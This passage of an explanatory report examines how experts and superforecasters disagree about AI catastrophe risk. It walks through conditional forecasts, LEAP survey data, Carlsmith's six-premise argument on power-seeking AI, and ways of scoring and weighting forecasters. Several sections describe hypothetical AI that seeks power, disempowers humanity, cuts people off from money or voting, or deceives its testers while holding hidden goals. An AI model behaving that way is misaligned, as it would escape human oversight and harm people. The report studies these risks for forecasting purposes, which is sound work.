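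Conformity can also keep a disagreement going. In the 2023 project, both groups said they would pay close attention if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects trust in those peers' reasoning than a wish to fit in. Either way, if members of a group all wait for the others to change their minds first, they may keep their estimates long after the arguments for them have weakened.

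## Conditional and decomposed questions

A single probability of disaster rests on many smaller judgments, which a survey can ask about separately. A conditional question asks how likely an outcome is if some other event happens. A decomposed question splits the path to an outcome into steps and asks about each one. People whose overall probabilities differ can then see which of the smaller judgments they disagree about, as the skeptics and concerned participants did when they looked for cruxes.

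### The arithmetic of a crux

The law of total probability connects the parts of an estimate to the whole. If U is the outcome of interest and C is a possible crux, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

The overall estimate is an average of two conditional estimates, one if C happens and one if it doesn't, weighted by how likely C is. Two people can therefore reach different overall estimates because they disagree about whether C will happen or about what it would mean. The first kind of disagreement will end once people see whether C happens, but the second usually comes from their background theories.

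A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. The value of information measures both at once. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the amount by which learning the answer to C would, on average, reduce a person's uncertainty about U. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 for an estimate of 50% and falls to 0 as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%:

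H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U if not C))]

Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% has little uncertainty for an answer to remove, so every crux scores close to zero on this scale. Researchers therefore often divide the result by H(P(U)), which gives the share of the person's present uncertainty that the answer would remove. Dai and colleagues warn that other measures, such as the average change in the estimate, can rank the same questions differently.

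### LEAP's slow and rapid futures

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. The same people answer every few weeks, whereas each round of the ESPAI has different respondents, so LEAP can show whether individuals change their minds.

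Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, which is useful because people can agree on a number for incompatible reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions. But some panelists attributed the high value of AI companies to a bubble, and others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff.

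The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about catastrophes that kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe of this size under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

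| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose two readers accept the figures for 2100 and consider only these two scenarios. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance, so their estimate of the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. The other gives it an 80% chance and gets 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. They agree on the risk in each scenario and differ only about how fast AI will improve.

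This example is only illustrative, because it leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario. A reader who gives 20% to rapid progress and 40% each to moderate and slow progress would get an overall risk between 3.6% and 6.8% if they put the risk in the moderate scenario between 2% and 10%. The two medians may also come from different experts, so combining them may not give the median expert's overall estimate. LEAP's own 23% for rapid progress can't be used as the weight either, because it is a predicted share of votes rather than a probability, as the critic titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

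Even so, in this example, changing the weights on different speeds of progress can only move the total between 2% and 10%. The median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration put existential catastrophe, a much worse outcome, at 20%. Someone with that view must disagree with the median LEAP expert about what powerful AI would do, however soon they expect it.

Finding out which scenario came true would remove only about 7.5% of the first reader's uncertainty and 3% of the second's, despite the fivefold difference in risk between the scenarios, because even at 10% it remains far from clear whether the catastrophe will happen. (The average change in the estimate would be the same for both readers, about 2.6 percentage points.) The fivefold difference also doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Respondents who imagine rapid progress may also imagine fiercer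 competition and weaker regulation, which might persist if progress slowed.

In their explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but their theories differed on whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters have usually been less worried than experts. Because they gave a higher estimate here, their lower estimates of extinction in earlier studies probably don't come from expecting AI to work safely.

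Experts also differed over which disasters to blame on AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If two people predicted the same pandemic, started by someone who had asked a chatbot for advice, only one might include it in their estimate of AI risk.

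Comparing the two sources of disagreement properly requires the same people to give both the conditional forecasts and the probability of each scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this for the US economy. In its moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere humans can. The scenarios cover only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as humans, not how widely people use it.

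In the survey, most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about the effects of highly capable AI, and less of it was about how soon such AI will arrive. Economists' growth forecasts were fairly close together when no scenario was set. When they were asked to assume rapid AI progress, their central forecast was 3.5% a year, but the range of plausible outcomes widened. Growth is a very different outcome from extinction, but there is some evidence of the same pattern for risk.

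### Asking experts what would change their minds

LEAP's organizers wrote the scenarios themselves. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, let experts propose the conditions. A conditional tree starts from a person's current estimate and branches according to whether certain events happen, with a revised estimate at the end of each branch. The team built its trees in four steps:

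1. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters gave their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would raise it a lot, usually at three successive dates.
2. Staff turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.
3. Eight skeptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views stood in for them. This helped the team to choose a shorter list, to which it added two popular questions from forecasting websites.
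4. The same superforecasters and 11 concerned experts estimated how likely the events on the list were and how likely extinction would be if they happened. Each expert saw only three or six of the questions.

The superforecasters, who had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration, put extinction at 0.25% on average, while the experts put it at 16.8%. For each question, the table shows how much of each group's uncertainty the answer would remove and by what factor the event would multiply the group's estimate.

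| Event | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters / experts | Estimate multiplied by, superforecasters / experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet | 3.55% / 1.26% | 13.4 / 1.9 |
| By 2030, specialists think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% / 0.18% | 1.9 / 0.8 |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 1.59% / 3.00% | 2.4 / 1.4 |
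| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% / 10.19% | 1.3 / 4.2 |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% / 14.71% | 0.8 / 1.5 |

The event in the last row makes the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The experts presumably pictured powerful systems that nobody had managed to align. The pathogen question also moves the two groups in opposite directions. Agreeing on whether these events will happen would therefore not resolve their disagreement about the risk.

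The exact figures mean little because only four to six experts answered each question. None of the differences in average value between questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the first row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Good cruxes are hard to find even on ordinary subjects. When Dai and colleagues had eight language models propose cruxes for 293 questions from a prediction market, the best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing.

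Seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of four events: the first three in the table, and a disaster in which AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively. If all four happened, their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high, at about 10%. That is still well below the 16.8% that the experts gave with none of these events having happened.

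By then the superforecasters' starting average was 0.94%, not 0.25%, because two of the seven had raised their estimates about fourfold. They may have been reacting to several months of news about AI, but working through the scenarios may also have changed their minds. If so, asking forecasters to break an estimate into parts can change their overall estimate.

### If AI research speeds up

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on whether experts who agreed about AI's abilities would also agree about the consequences. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth in "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms)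 as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

When both groups assumed that AI would succeed at month-long projects, the gap between their forecasts fell from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. This looks like a useful crux, whereas neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat humans on a set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027.

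The extreme effects included disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For these effects, the gap remained even when respondents assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast. Both groups raised their estimates by similar, small factors, so estimates that were very small to begin with stayed very small.

The two groups' written reasons suggest that they were imagining different scenarios. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. A more detailed condition might have removed that difference. But the superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme effects, and an AI benchmark can't test either claim. METR describes the results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and participants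 sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In the studies above, each condition is an event that would make disaster more or less likely. An estimate can also follow a single route to disaster step by step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this for systems that make plans, understand how power over people could help them, and surpass the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying them gives the probability that the whole chain happens by 2070:

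65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen to over 10%. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, had asked other people to review the argument and give their own numbers. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, the philosopher David Wallace, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. A group of superforecasters did the same exercise in 2023.

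| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
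| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | – | 70% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Wallace and the engineer both arrive at 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that such systems will be feasible by 2070, but thinks serious failures very likely if they are feasible, tempting to build and hard to make safe. The engineer expects the systems but thinks that warnings and corrections will prevent serious failures. A survey that asked only for the total would record them as agreeing. Yet if such systems became feasible tomorrow, removing the first premise would raise Wallace's estimate to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. (This counts Wallace's missing sixth premise as certain.)

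The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. The product of those three is 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, while the product of the last three is 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters were more convinced that unsafe systems would be easier to build than safe ones, and far more confident that people would contain the damage. In the METR pilot, too, the superforecasters' doubts were mainly about what powerful AI would do to society.

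(Their six figures multiply to only 0.2%, not 1%. Combining a group's answers premise by premise gives a different result from multiplying each person's answers first and then combining the totals, which is the same difficulty as with LEAP's medians.)

The full range of reviews was even wider. David Thorstad, a philosopher, put the total at 0.00002%, mainly because of low estimates for the third premise (0.1%) and the fifth (0.5%). Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, put it above 77%.

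### Whether chains of premises mislead

A chain covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith concedes that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false, for example if someone built such systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. The 5% is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The chain also leaves out disasters that people cause by misusing AI. Karl, who puts the risk at 5% because of misuse, might assign the chain a probability near zero, and a reader who took that number as an estimate of all AI risk would wrongly conclude that Karl sees almost none.

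Multiplication can also make the total too low, because many people hesitate to give any premise more than about 90%. Six premises at 90% multiply to 53%, while six at 97% multiply to 83%. Critics call this underestimation the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry, gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his six answers multiply to only 44%.

A related mistake is to treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each of two failures has a 10% probability if they are competent and a 90% probability if they are incompetent. Each failure is 50% likely on its own, and multiplying gives a 25% probability of both. But the first failure is strong evidence of incompetence, so the second is 82% likely once the first has happened, and the correct probability of both is 41%. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth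 premise, readers have to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. If they keep today's confidence in governments and companies, their estimate will be too low.

Carlsmith tried to check for these biases by rewriting the argument with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith deliberately made the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. A better test would randomly assign people to evaluate six premises, three premises, or only the final question.

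Carlsmith's other, stronger reply is that asking for the total directly has its own bias, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some outcomes do require many steps, and for those a low product is correct. A chain of estimates may be biased, but that doesn't show that an intuitive answer to the single question is any better.

The hardest objection to answer is that the choice of steps already assumes a theory. In Carlsmith's chain, disaster requires six things to happen, and humanity is safe if any of them doesn't. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that this may bias readers toward low estimates. Lifland would prefer to ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which may also require several things to go right. If there are four, and each has an 80% chance given that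 the earlier ones succeed, humanity has only a 41% chance of reaching safety. Reluctance to give high probabilities therefore makes the future look more dangerous in Lifland's version and safer in Carlsmith's.

Both ways of dividing up the future should logically give the same answer, but people tend to choose the one that fits their view of what happens by default. They ask what would have to go wrong if they expect society to correct its mistakes, and what would have to go right if they don't. Carlsmith also wrote versions in positive terms, such as "there won't be strong incentives" to build these systems. But these keep the steps of the negative versions, six in one case and three in the other. Humanity is still safe if any one step toward disaster doesn't happen, so the positive versions don't answer Lifland's objection.

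Carlsmith defends the six premises by saying that they correspond to his own main uncertainties, and that learning one was false would make him far less worried. That justifies using the chain of premises to explain his estimate, but not requiring everyone else to use it. For example, Soares replaced the six premises with three broader ones. A survey could let respondents choose between several chains or write their own, and their choice would be evidence about their theories.

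### Estimates that no event will check

Only one of the scenarios in a conditional forecast can happen. If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, nobody will learn whether 2% was the right estimate for slow progress. LEAP's near-term questions can at least be scored for the scenario that happens, but forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 will take decades to score even for that scenario.

Adding conditions can narrow down where people disagree, but the last probability in any chain still depends on a theory about how AI or society works. A survey could use the theory itself as the condition. Ruth and Karl might both say that the risk is 30% if capable AI systems have hidden goals of their own and 2% if they don't. They would then disagree only about how likely such goals are. If Ruth said 90% and Karl said 10%, their overall risk estimates would be about 27% and 5%. They would know exactly what they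 disagree about, but neither would have a new reason to change their answer, and there is no set date by which they will find out who was right.

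## Forecasts scored against what happened

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but many of the people who made them also made forecasts with earlier deadlines, some of which have passed. If one group has been much more accurate so far, giving its estimates of long-run risk more weight is justified only if skill at short-run forecasts carries over to long-run ones, or if the theory that produced the good forecasts also produced the risk estimates.

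### What the XPT's participants got right

The XPT, the 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, included 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

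| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The ratios work like the likelihood ratios in Ruth and Karl's example. Multiplying the three benchmark ratios gives about 17, so someone who began at even odds between the two groups would now favor the experts by about 17 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Including the Olympiad raises the odds to 65 to 1.

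These figures greatly overstate the case for the experts. Multiplying the ratios treats the outcomes as independent, but all four depended largely on how quickly language models improved after 2022. In the extreme case, if that one fact settled all four questions, and the experts had given rapid improvement a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%, the four results would count as one, with a ratio of 2.5. A reader who started at even odds should then put about 71% on the experts. The right figure is probably somewhere between that and the result of multiplying all four ratios.

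Neither group shares a single theory. Two experts who expected fast progress get the same credit, even if one thinks AI will remain a controllable tool and the other fears a takeover. Some experts may also have done better just because they had read more of the latest research, not because they had a better theory.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The AI and climate specialists were probably mostly different people, but if experts generally expect fast change in their own field, that habit would have made their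 forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

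### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

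Because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, the study could have missed a weak relationship. But for now, nobody can use the views of the best forecasters in the XPT to argue that the risk must be high, or that it must be low.

More results will arrive in 2030, and some will be much stronger evidence than others. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

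The same arithmetic applies to extinction. The XPT's median AI expert gave a 97% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 99.62%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03. The gap was much larger in the adversarial collaboration, with risk estimates of 20% and 0.12%, but the ratio would still be only 1.25. Survival would therefore do little to show which group had been right, and nobody could score the forecasts if humanity died out.

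### Predictions for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later reviewed predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. These people mostly expected rapid progress, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI above 10%.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
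| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

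The forecasters predicted several benchmark results well but did badly on effects outside the lab. Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the survey's outdated starting figure. But even measured from the corrected figure of about $6.4 billion, revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters who explained their answers had assumed it would double or triple.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at forecasting the benchmarks than people who expected it later. Their average score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the others, a negligible difference given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

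People with longer timelines generally forecast lower benchmark scores, at least on FrontierMath. But as Epoch AI points out, someone can also expect HLMI to be far off because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it. How well benchmarks measure that progress is a central disagreement between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. If they both predict a score of 80% on next year's coding benchmark and the result is 80%, it doesn't favor either of them.

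Revenue is a better test of that disagreement, because people who think benchmark gains have little practical value should expect sales to lag behind. The 2025 result counts somewhat against them, but it doesn't settle the matter, since businesses can pay for useful tools that are still far from replacing their staff.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

In its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked its panel about the 80% time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluator METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts how often an AI system succeeds at tasks of different lengths. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time.

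When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

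*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours can't be compared directly with what LEAP's experts predicted, because they are for 50% success and come from a new, harder set of tasks. But if the 80% horizon grew at a similar rate, it would have taken only about two weeks to get from 3.1 hours to 3.4. The panel's median forecasts were almost certainly too low.

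Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the 50% horizon did better than she expected. Cotra, who had come third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. After a model reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast already much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

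The measurements are uncertain enough to affect which forecasters look accurate. The 95% range for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The statistical method matters too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

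### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less and a quarter gave at least 50%.

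About a year later, by September 8, 2026, an AI system at OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, with a version that a computer can check. A formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

LEAP's question may still resolve as "No" for 2027. Under the rule in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the answer is "No" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that a solution was found by AI, or by people who say that AI gave them substantial help. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

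The Clay Mathematics Institute has been cautious so far. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem in September as having "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) referred in December to "claims" that the problem had been settled, and defended an unhurried evaluation. Neither statement clearly meets LEAP's rule. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so it can't award one for the September proof before September 2028. LEAP's rule requires only a report, but the institute may not want to commit itself before then.

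Some panelists had foreseen this and gave low forecasts for 2027 because of the waiting period. Others gave low forecasts because they thought current AI couldn't do creative mathematics. If the question resolves as "No", panelists in both groups who answered 3% will get the same excellent score, although one group was wrong about the mathematics.

The panelists' written reasons are more useful than the score. Panelists who gave high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had predicted in January 2025 that the company would solve one of the seven problems (it turned out to be Navier–Stokes) in 12 to 18 months. They were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about the company. Many who gave low forecasts thought such problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that current systems couldn't make, or entirely new AI designs. One cited the Clay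 Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems.

This disagreement was between theories of what current AI can do. The proof is strong evidence against the more skeptical theory, assuming OpenAI's system is broadly the same type of AI. So short-run results can sometimes help us choose between theories, but neither of these theories was about whether AI is dangerous.

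### Weighting experts by their record

The best-known way to turn track records into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for combining experts' judgments about technical risks. It has five steps:

1. Experts answer a set of questions to which the organizers already know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
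2. The organizers count how many true values fall into each of the four ranges that these percentiles create. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the middle ranges and 5% above the highest figure.
3. They calculate a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match these percentages at least as badly by chance.
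4. They calculate an information score, which is higher the more an expert narrows down the plausible values.
5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

The calibration score is

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in range i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table applies the formula to three imaginary experts who each answered 20 questions.

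| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

An expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving very precise answers. Narrower ranges might double or triple the information score, but the third expert's calibration is thousands of times worse than the first's. Giving extremely wide ranges doesn't help much either, because the information score will be low.

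The model relies on the test questions being similar to the question that matters, because calibration on one subject doesn't guarantee calibration on another. Some of the forecasters for 2025 gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which is very close to the target, but for the AI companies' revenue only 58% did. Extinction is much less like a benchmark score than revenue is, and there are no past human extinctions to use as test questions.

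Even with a perfect measure of forecasters' skill, we could not tell which of their rival theories is right. Suppose Ruth and Karl, who disagree about why AI systems deceive their testers, each forecast 20 benchmark scores. Their theories give them no reason to forecast different scores. If they are equally skilled, they will earn equal weights, even after forecasting another hundred such benchmarks.

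If their skills differ, the result can be misleading. Suppose Karl is better at reading trend charts and so gets 90% of the weight. The average of their estimates after the report of deception then falls from 11% to about 6% because of Karl's skill with charts, which has no bearing on whether AI systems have goals of their own.

### Pace and danger

Someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about how dangerous it will be. But pace does affect the risk by a given date, since AI can't cause a disaster in 2060 if nobody has built the relevant systems by then. People whose low risk estimates depend on slow progress should therefore raise them after the results of the past few years.

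For many skeptics, though, slow progress was not the main reason for their low risk estimates. The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's six premises already gave an 80% chance that systems capable of seeking power would be feasible by 2070. If they became certain of this and changed nothing else, their overall risk estimate would rise from 1% to 1.25%.

LEAP's eighth wave also suggests that people who expect faster AI progress don't necessarily expect worse results. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. But 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. These answers don't measure their views on extinction, because someone can expect a positive effect overall and still see a small chance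 of catastrophe.

The survey for 2025 had some questions that related more closely to danger, including whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI attributes the miss mainly to forecasters underestimating how much AI could help people without expertise. That is still a finding about capability, while estimates of the danger depend on whether anyone will use such help to kill people and whether safeguards will stop them. OpenAI also controlled the ratings, and it dropped its persuasion category before the year ended, so nobody could score the question about that one.

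### Questions on which the theories differ

A test is useful only if it has an early deadline and the rival theories imply clearly different probabilities for its result. For Ruth and Karl, rerunning a deception test without the cues that might have prompted deception would meet both conditions.

Research on whether AI can speed up its own development offers another test. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks recent evidence of rapid progress strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research. He thinks it only moderately supports the further conclusion, which people often draw from the same evidence, that this automation will set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating.

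The second depends on a feedback loop. Better AI does more research work, which increases the total research effort, which produces better AI. A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the middle step. Davidson argues that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest theories of such a bottleneck, though the limit could still appear later. One forecasting question could be whether AI labor will make research five times as fast without a matching increase in computing power. People who expect an early bottleneck should give this a much lower probability than people who expect an explosion. Research at that speed would still not show that the resulting systems are dangerous.

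LEAP already includes some of the questions needed to test disagreements about danger itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about smaller disasters caused by AI, and separately about the chance that a major government will restrict the release of a model. A question combining the two would test the dispute over whether society learns from smaller disasters in time to prevent larger ones. For example, if AI causes at least 50 deaths in a single event, will a major government restrict a model's release within a year?

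Suppose people who trust society to correct its mistakes give an 80% chance that a government will restrict AI after it kills at least 50 people, and people who don't give 30%. If a government then acts, someone who began at even odds should become 73% confident that society corrects its mistakes. If none acts, their confidence should fall to 22%. No number of benchmark scores could change their view that much. But a government might act for unrelated reasons, or impose a restriction that does nothing for safety, so the question would have to specify what counts. The forecasts also couldn't be scored until after the deaths had occurred.

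## The mathematics of combining estimates

Few questions would show which theory is right, and few of those have answers yet. In the meantime, anyone who wants one figure from a divided group has to pool the estimates, which means combining them with a formula. The ESPAI's best-known numbers come from two different formulas. The 5% for extinction is a median, while the 2047 date for HLMI comes from averaging probabilities. Averaging the extinction answers would have given 16.2%.

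### Three formulas and a divided panel

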